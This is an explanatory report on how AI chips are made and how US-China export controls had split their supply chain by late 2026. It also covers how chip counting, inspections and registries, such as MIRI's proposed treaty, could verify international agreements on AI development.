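# The splitting of the AI chip supply chain and the verification of AI development in the United States and China

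## How AI chips are made and what verifying AI development means

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used one in 2023 and 2024 and is still the standard against which others are compared. Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative. To train a leading model, a developer links thousands of these chips together and runs them for months. Almost all AI chips are made through a single supply chain, and a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan carry out its hardest steps.

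The AI chip supply chain has begun to split. Since 2018 the US government has tightened its export controls to slow China's progress in advanced chips. These controls require a government licence before listed goods or technology may go to certain countries or users. The Chinese government had already set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and self-reliance remains its policy.

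The division of the AI chip supply chain bears on whether the United States and China could ever check each other's AI development. When asked whether his government would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might continue. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats that answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma", in which two rivals may both prefer restraint but neither holds back because neither can confirm that the other has. Many technical proposals for resolving the dilemma start with the chips.

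### From design software to data centre

A chip starts as a design file, in which engineers lay out its tens of billions of transistors using electronic design automation (EDA) software. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the EDA arm of Germany's Siemens dominate the market for this software. The US government regards it as a chokepoint and required licences for sales to China for part of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

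Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. Nvidia is by far the largest of these designers. Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, analysts measure shipments in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. On this measure, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5 percent of the total for five large designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with 976,000. AMD and Amazon each had a little over 220,000, and Huawei had 132,000, about 3 percent.

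A fab (chip factory) then prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. One machine projects the pattern for a layer onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern or deposit material into it, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The finest layers of a leading chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Japanese firms are leading suppliers of the coatings and of other fab equipment.

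Most chip designers hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the research firm TrendForce's figure for the "pure-play" foundry market, which covers every kind of chip, including cheap and old ones. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of advanced chips, which include AI chips, at roughly 90 percent. Samsung and China's SMIC had 5.9 and 5.4 percent of the overall foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). SMIC earns much of its revenue from older kinds of chip, so its share is a poor guide to how many AI chips China can make.

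The logic die cut from the wafer is the part that calculates. It needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside it. HBM has become the most expensive part of the product. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63 percent of component spending on AI chips by the end of 2025, against 13 or 14 percent for the logic dies. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent, Samsung's at 33 and Micron's at 18 (the rounded figures add up to 101).

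Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix in sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion. Bernstein's analysts used South Korea's published export statistics, broken down by the regions where each company works. Outsiders can evidently learn a fair amount about this trade from public data, without visiting a factory.

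Packaging joins the logic die and the memory stacks. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), they sit side by side on a layer of silicon that wires them together. TSMC controls essentially all of this packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Capacity grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later. Fabs usually make the logic die about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before shipping.

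An inspector with limited staff who wanted to count AI chips would do better at the packaging plants and memory makers than at the fabs, where AI chips share production lines with many other products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Much of the rest of that logic production went into phones, PCs and networking gear. A wafer on the CoWoS line will therefore very probably become AI chips, while an advanced wafer leaving a TSMC fab could go into many kinds of product.

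Even there, an outside count is incomplete. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of HBM supply that Epoch AI could not assign to any of the four designers rose to about 38 percent. That fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US controls took effect, but the data are not enough to determine who holds the unassigned memory.

Assemblers then mount the packaged chips in servers, along with ordinary processors and networking and cooling equipment. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work. Server assembly is probably the easiest step in the chain for a newcomer to take over.

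The servers go to data centres, where ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The largest site held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025.

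### Why limits on AI tend to start with chips

Training a model takes algorithms, data, electricity and skilled people as well as chips, and one could in principle try to control any of these. Algorithms are the least promising because the code for a training method fits on a memory stick and can be copied for free. Data is nearly as easy to hide. Electricity is hard to hide, but inspectors who accounted for all of it would have to look into the whole economy, including steel mills and hospitals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, that compute (the computing power used to train or run AI) is the resource a verification regime could account for with the least intrusion.

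A chip is an object. It sits in one place at a time, nobody can copy it over a network, and making another takes months of work in plants that very few companies know how to run. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse compare it with uranium, which nuclear inspectors follow from one facility to the next. (Ammann has an interest here, having helped to design a scheme for monitoring AI with hardware.)

They also point out that the comparison with nuclear inspection fails in two ways. An inspector can sample uranium and measure how far it has been enriched, which distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material. Computation leaves no such trace, so a chip that spent six months on a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one that spent them answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors can also estimate how long a state would need to produce enough material for a weapon, and they use this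 to decide how often to visit. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for AI, because the relation between compute and a model's capabilities is too poorly understood.

Counting chips also becomes less effective over time. Algorithms improve and chips get faster, so each year a developer needs fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. Unless an agreement based on counting chips kept lowering its thresholds, it would only delay developers from reaching that level. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced AI development, so that governments have time to prepare defences before a new capability spreads.

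### Rating a chip and sizing a training run

H100-equivalents work well for measuring a stock of chips, but export rules need a score for each chip model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, about 989.5 trillion operations a second, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. Multiplying by bit length prevents a seller from getting a chip under the export-control threshold by quoting its speed at a different precision.

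The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations performed over the whole run. Suppose a developer uses 5,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, but real training uses only part of that capacity, say 40 percent. The cluster then performs 5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

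The 40 percent in that calculation is an assumption, and it accounts for much of the uncertainty in such estimates. H100-equivalents and TPP avoid the problem by using rated speeds, but they can therefore overstate how much useful work a chip with slow memory or poor links to other chips will do.

### The four tasks of verification

Baker and colleagues define verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they have agreed on. In terms borrowed from computer security, a Prover tries to show that it has complied, and a Verifier tries to find out whether it has. The rules might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely, or to stop developing a model that fails. The Prover begins by declaring which large computing clusters it owns and what it has run on them. Baker and colleagues treat punishing violations as a separate matter and leave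 it to governments.

Their scheme covers only large-scale activity, meaning the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. (The imaginary training run above would just about qualify.) A lower bar would pull in university clusters and eventually home computers. Within that scope they divide the job into four tasks:

1. Check that the Prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, with the stated code and data.
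2. Check that those models, data and code have the properties the rules require, for instance by running safety tests on them.
3. Account for all the use of known data centres, so that no secret training run hides among the declared ones.
4. Show that there are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same work.

If all four checks succeed, no large violation remains possible: everything declared complies, and nothing is undeclared. The logic also runs the other way. A state that means to cheat will look for the task at which it is least likely to get caught. If a Verifier has a 90 percent chance of catching a violation at three of the tasks and a 30 percent chance at the remaining one, the regime as a whole offers about 30 percent. (This leaves aside a cheat who commits a small violation under each heading and adds them up.)

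The Verifier would check and test declared models, and account for known data centres, at sites whose locations it already knows. To check a training claim, it could re-run random segments of the training on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have vetted and guard. To look for undeclared use, it could fit power meters, or devices that sample the traffic between chips, and see whether the totals match the declared work. None of these checks requires knowing how many chips TSMC packaged. Who made the chips can still matter if the Verifier wants to rely on their built-in security features, because a chip from an untrusted factory may have a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in separate devices attached from outside, which the two sides could vet together.

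The most direct method they describe for finding hidden data centres is to follow the chain of custody, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. The number of chips unaccounted for is the number ever made, minus those destroyed and those in declared data centres, so it can't be more accurate than the count of chips made. While nearly all AI chips pass through TSMC's packaging lines and carry memory from three companies, a Verifier with access to those firms' records could get an almost complete count without needing Chinese officials to supply it. Once China has a full supply chain of its own, the count will also depend on China declaring its output and someone else verifying that declaration.

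The first number also has to be precise, because 5,000 H100-equivalents are only 0.025 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Public estimates are far less precise than that. Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on revenues and press reports, are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Production records would be far more precise. A higher threshold would also reduce the precision needed, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical. Chips already in use are harder to count, since inspectors would have to trace their locations and owners.

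Some ways of looking for a hidden data centre do not depend on the supply chain. Satellites can spot large buildings and their waste heat, but Baker and colleagues consider satellite images only a supplement, because a state could build underground or spread the work over many small sites. They rate whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage more highly. All three could begin with little preparation and would work the same way regardless of who made the chips. It is unclear how effective they would be, because a government could confine a secret project to a small group of loyal people and keep them under watch. That group can get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

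## How far the US and Chinese chip supply chains have separated

A count of the AI chips that TSMC packages covers Chinese AI development only to the extent that Chinese companies use those chips. They still use a great many at the end of 2026. Chinese companies have drawn on the foreign supply chain by buying finished chips, renting computing power abroad, and using foreign factories, tools and materials to make Chinese-designed chips. Licensed sales of Nvidia's stronger AI chips to China have stopped for now. Renting was growing fast until the US government restricted it on 19 November 2026. Trade in tools and materials continues under a mix of licences, and the US and Chinese governments have each suspended some of their harshest measures until January 2027.

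### Finished chips

The American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover most of those as well. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up tiered licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

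US policy then moved towards allowing more sales. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that after a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is also 15,832.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January. Until then, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to send such a chip to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a separate limit. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not. The rule also caps the total performance of any one product shipped to China at 50 percent of the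 total shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia sells a million H200s to American customers, it can send at most half a million to China, and that limit stops rising once American buyers move on to newer chips.

BIS followed the January rule with guidance on 31 May. By the autumn an exporter needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in a third country. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the licensed H200s passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. American officials should therefore have a good count of them.

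By May the US government had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The Chinese government has been steering Chinese companies towards domestic chips. According to press reports in November 2025, officials told data-centre projects with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 percent complete. Private firms had more freedom to buy foreign chips. In mid-2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. For inference, which means running finished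 models, the government wanted them to favour Chinese processors.

The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but the Chinese government had neither approved nor formally refused the rest.

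Because the H200 and the H100 have the same rated speed, the Hong Kong stock would amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025. But that figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, while Chinese firms have been ordering a much weaker Nvidia card at a sticker price of nearly $12,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or they arrived by a route other than licensed sales, or the anonymous estimate is too high.

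On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule is still in force, so sales could resume without a new US policy decision, but they would again need Chinese import approval.

### Rented computing abroad

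A Chinese developer that cannot bring Nvidia chips into China can still use them over the internet. For example, an operator in Malaysia might buy and install the chips, and the developer would log in from Beijing and receive only the results of the computation. American law allowed this for years. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

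Chinese AI firms had come to rent much of their computing power. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. It also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this overseas capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The projection was made before the November restrictions.

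Together, the two figures imply that Chinese firms have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, including 2.3 million at home. This is only a rough cross-check, since the estimates come from different organisations and may not count the same things. Still, the projected gain of 1.8 million H100-equivalents in one year is three times the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. Most of the easily available growth was in renting.

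The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while the public can still comment. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's term. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and, according to the bureau's announcement, wrote the rule.

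BIS controls the chips in rented computers but has not decided that renting out a computer is itself an export. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is there. The same applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers only later, its owner or operator needs the licence, even if the owner had no part in the original purchase.

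A significant volume is a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000 across all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the control begins at about 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it begins at about 330 chips. The largest data centre in June 2025 had about 400 times as much computing power as the threshold. Running 760 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That number of chips is well below the thousands that Baker and colleagues had in mind for an international agreement.

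The threshold counts only the computing power that Chinese companies can access, so a giant data centre that rents them a few hundred chips stays outside the control. An operator cannot avoid the control by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

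Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's current statements on the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. The 2009 and 2014 opinions are an obvious reason to contest them. BIS will judge each licence application case by case, so how much renting survives depends on decisions it has only begun to consider.

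The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an obvious use for such a system, but it could also train a language model on the same chips overnight. To enforce the exemption, BIS would need evidence of what the chips in a known data centre are doing, which it can't get from the chip count or the customer's name. Inspectors checking declared data centres under an international agreement would have the same difficulty.

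The November rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the customer's clients are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted elsewhere, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the licence if the exporter files the required reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for BIS to grant a licence, though both routes produce records. Exporters and data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

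Companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access "sets everyone back in China" and could lengthen the development of a future version of Tencent's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance, and at least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia. Benjamin Ho, an equity strategist at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are most exposed, because they would have to rent from larger Chinese rivals that are short of chips themselves.

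The rented chips were probably among the easier parts of Chinese AI for a foreign inspector to see. TSMC had made most of them, known companies owned them, and they were in countries that both governments deal with. Work that moves from Malaysia to a data centre in China is out of reach of American licensing officials, particularly if it also switches to Chinese chips. In the short run, though, BIS may learn more about Chinese computing abroad from the licence applications than it has ever known.

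### Foreign factories, tools and materials

If the law allowed it, a Chinese company that designs AI chips but owns no fab could have TSMC or Samsung make them. Since January 2025, BIS has tried to prevent this by presuming that any advanced logic chip a foundry makes for another company is an AI chip for data centres, and therefore needs a licence, unless someone shows otherwise. The simplest way to overcome the presumption is for the designer to be on BIS's list of approved or authorised companies. A designer that is not on the list could instead rely on an approved packaging company to confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

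The November rule closes some of these routes, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based. *미, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the old route through approved packagers as a "fast track" that BIS has largely shut to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. South Korean companies worry about the effect on legitimate business, since Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging firms used the same route for customers abroad.

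Several Chinese chip designers quickly said they were ready for tighter US export controls. Biren Technology said it had already replaced the relevant components and services with domestic or in-house ones, and Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame pointed to their Chinese partners, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The companies had good reason to reassure investors, because shares in Biren and Iluvatar had just fallen to their lowest level since listing. An industry analyst told Yicai that even designers with plenty of orders might have to reassess when they could get manufacturing capacity and how much. SMIC, the foundry most of them would turn to, was running at 98 percent of capacity, and DeepSeek was among the buyers waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

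The separation in chipmaking tools began earlier and is less complete. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, but Chinese fabs bought large numbers of its older machines, along with American and Japanese equipment, and still depend on this equipment.

The Affiliates Rule, the largest American measure now suspended, would greatly affect this trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods, but a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule, issued in September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. After about six weeks, BIS suspended it for a year as part of the truce with China, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

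China has similar leverage through its hold on raw materials. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and polishing powders. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exporting seven of them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, go into high-performance magnets, including those in the motors that position wafers inside chip-making machines. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a kind of reach that American chip controls have long had. The October measures also included case-by-case review for rare earths meant for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below.

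China suspended the October controls for a year after the summit in late 2025 but, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes, it never suspended the April licensing requirements. A separate 2024 ban covers exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. China has suspended that ban too, but not the part of the same announcement that forbids dual-use exports to American military users. The main measures in early December 2026 were as follows.

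| Measure | Government | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | China | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods (October 2025) | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (2024) | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (2024) | China | In force |
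| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote-access, five-country and foundry rules (November 2026) | United States | In force |

The first suspensions lasted a year, while the extensions last two months. Trump and Xi agreed to only a short extension of the trade truce when they met in Washington in September (CNA, *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule took effect, but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

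Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November, with the rule in force, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and the other metals, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ministry could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse three days later. It may have preferred to save that threat for the talks in January.

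### What still crosses the divide

Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, may soon account for the largest legal flow of American AI hardware into China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. The main licence threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. If every card reached that limit, 3 million of them would equal about 900,000 H100s on paper, close to the total overseas capacity that the Institute for Progress expected for the end of 2026. They would do less in practice, because cards of this kind usually have slower memory and weaker links to one another, which hampers the training of large models. Delivery could also be delayed, as Chinese officials have already held up shipments of the H200 that Washington allowed.

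Some stronger chips still reach China through intermediaries. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year before, and servers with Blackwell chips cost over 20 million. Smaller rentals abroad remain legal, as do recommender systems of any size, and larger rentals can continue if BIS grants a licence. China still exports rare earths and gallium to the United States, some under Chinese licences and some only because restrictions are suspended until January.

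Licensed H200s no longer reach China. Blackwell chips, EUV machines and the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese designers need for their own chips cannot legally be sent there either, and a Chinese designer is now very unlikely to get an AI chip made at TSMC or Samsung. But China already has a large stock of chips from earlier years. Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, and those chips will keep working for years. A count based on TSMC's records could still cover most of the existing stock, but not the chips that Chinese fabs make from now on.

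## The case for registering chips while few companies make them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to start counting AI chips soon, while the records of TSMC and a few other suppliers still cover most of them. Its researchers believe that AI much smarter than people, built with anything like today's methods, would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to the most advanced AI development, which could last for decades. Even if the forecast is far-fetched, the chip count would still be useful, because a milder agreement would also have to establish where the chips are.

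Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty. In late 2025, they thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that delay would make it harder to enforce. Chips would spread to more owners, supply chain bottlenecks might ease, and governments might start building large secret AI facilities, which probably did not exist at the time. *AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, relies on a similar registry but aims for a different kind of agreement.

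### Following chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose looking for secret AI projects by tracking both chips and data centres, but they expect tracking chips to work better. They worry largely about distributed training, in which several data centres share one training run over a network. A developer could try to evade a treaty by spreading the work over sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, which monitors would miss if they watched only the giant sites. They add that a covert data centre may be hard to detect in any case, that chips are more directly tied than buildings to the activity a treaty would restrict, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

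Distributed training is still fairly limited. The largest successful run on scattered machines reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote part of the text of the AI 2040 plan. A government could probably do much better, because it could lay fast cables between a handful of its own sites.

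Only one of MIRI's reasons for registering chips, the narrowness of the supply chain, depends on who makes them. If China had a complete supply chain of its own, chips would be much harder to count, though a developer's buildings would still be a poor guide to what it can do because training can be distributed across sites.

### How many chips matter

The less computing a treaty allows, the more exact the count of chips has to be. Scher and colleagues suggest banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothetical run on 5,000 H100s described earlier would use 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times the 10²⁴ limit. At the same assumed speed, about 320 H100s could reach that limit in 90 days.

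They would also forbid anyone to keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The rule would therefore do much to stop a forbidden run on one small cluster, but very little to stop a smaller run that the owner should have reported.

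Even this protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 320 H100s today would take about 12 in three years, fewer than the treaty would let people keep unmonitored. They would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, though they show little enthusiasm for doing so.

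### From declaration to disposal

To start the registry, each government would declare the AI chips on its territory, with their owners and locations. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 2 percent of the chips on a declaration were missing or dummies, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). But sampling can only expose false entries in a declaration, not chips that a government left out of it.

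Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for undeclared chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblower tips and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. They consider the search worthwhile despite the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger of a hidden stock depends on its absolute size. A hundred thousand old chips could train a forbidden model even if they were only a thousandth of the world's supply. They also think a voluntary registry would be insufficient, because each government would assume that the other was holding chips back.

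The count of new chips would start at the factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists inspections of chip plants as a way to establish how many chips they make and whether these follow any agreed hardware rules. MIRI's draft treaty appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The accompanying notes are more detailed and suggest monitoring high-bandwidth memory, logic dies and every later step, including packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors would also track key equipment such as EUV machines.

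The notes argue that registering chips is feasible because most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. An inspector can also tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits, so registration need not burden the rest of the electronics industry much.

Inspectors who monitor several stages of production can check one record against another. For example, if each chip carries six memory stacks, a packaging plant that received 600,000 stacks in a month should have produced close to 100,000 chips. If it reports 90,000, inspectors can ask to see the leftover stacks and the failed parts. To hide 10,000 chips, the plant would also need false records from the memory maker, which today is a separate company, usually in South Korea.

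Each finished chip then needs a unique identifier. A serial number is enough for a paper registry, although someone could move a label from one chip to another. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to copy and could also let the chip report its location, if both sides trusted the hardware.

The registry would record every sale of a chip. Under MIRI's draft, member states could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but not to states outside the treaty. MIRI hopes this would give governments a reason to join. Companies in non-member states could still rent chips located in member states, where inspectors would monitor them, though *If Anyone Builds It* leaves open the option of banning such rentals too.

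Disposal would give owners a tempting opportunity to cheat. An owner could report 10,000 chips as burnt out but move them to a warehouse, and the registry would still account for every chip. Inspectors would therefore have to watch old chips being destroyed or examine the remains.

Finally, owners would gather their chips in sites where inspectors can monitor their use. The notes on chip use at If Anyone Builds It compare this with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which let a country without nuclear weapons run reactors if inspectors can confirm their peaceful purpose. Until remote monitoring is secure, inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously, or owners would have to switch the chips off. Armies and intelligence agencies may own more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI, so the draft allows less intrusive checks for sensitive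 sites. The notes acknowledge that other governments might well see those exceptions as unfair.

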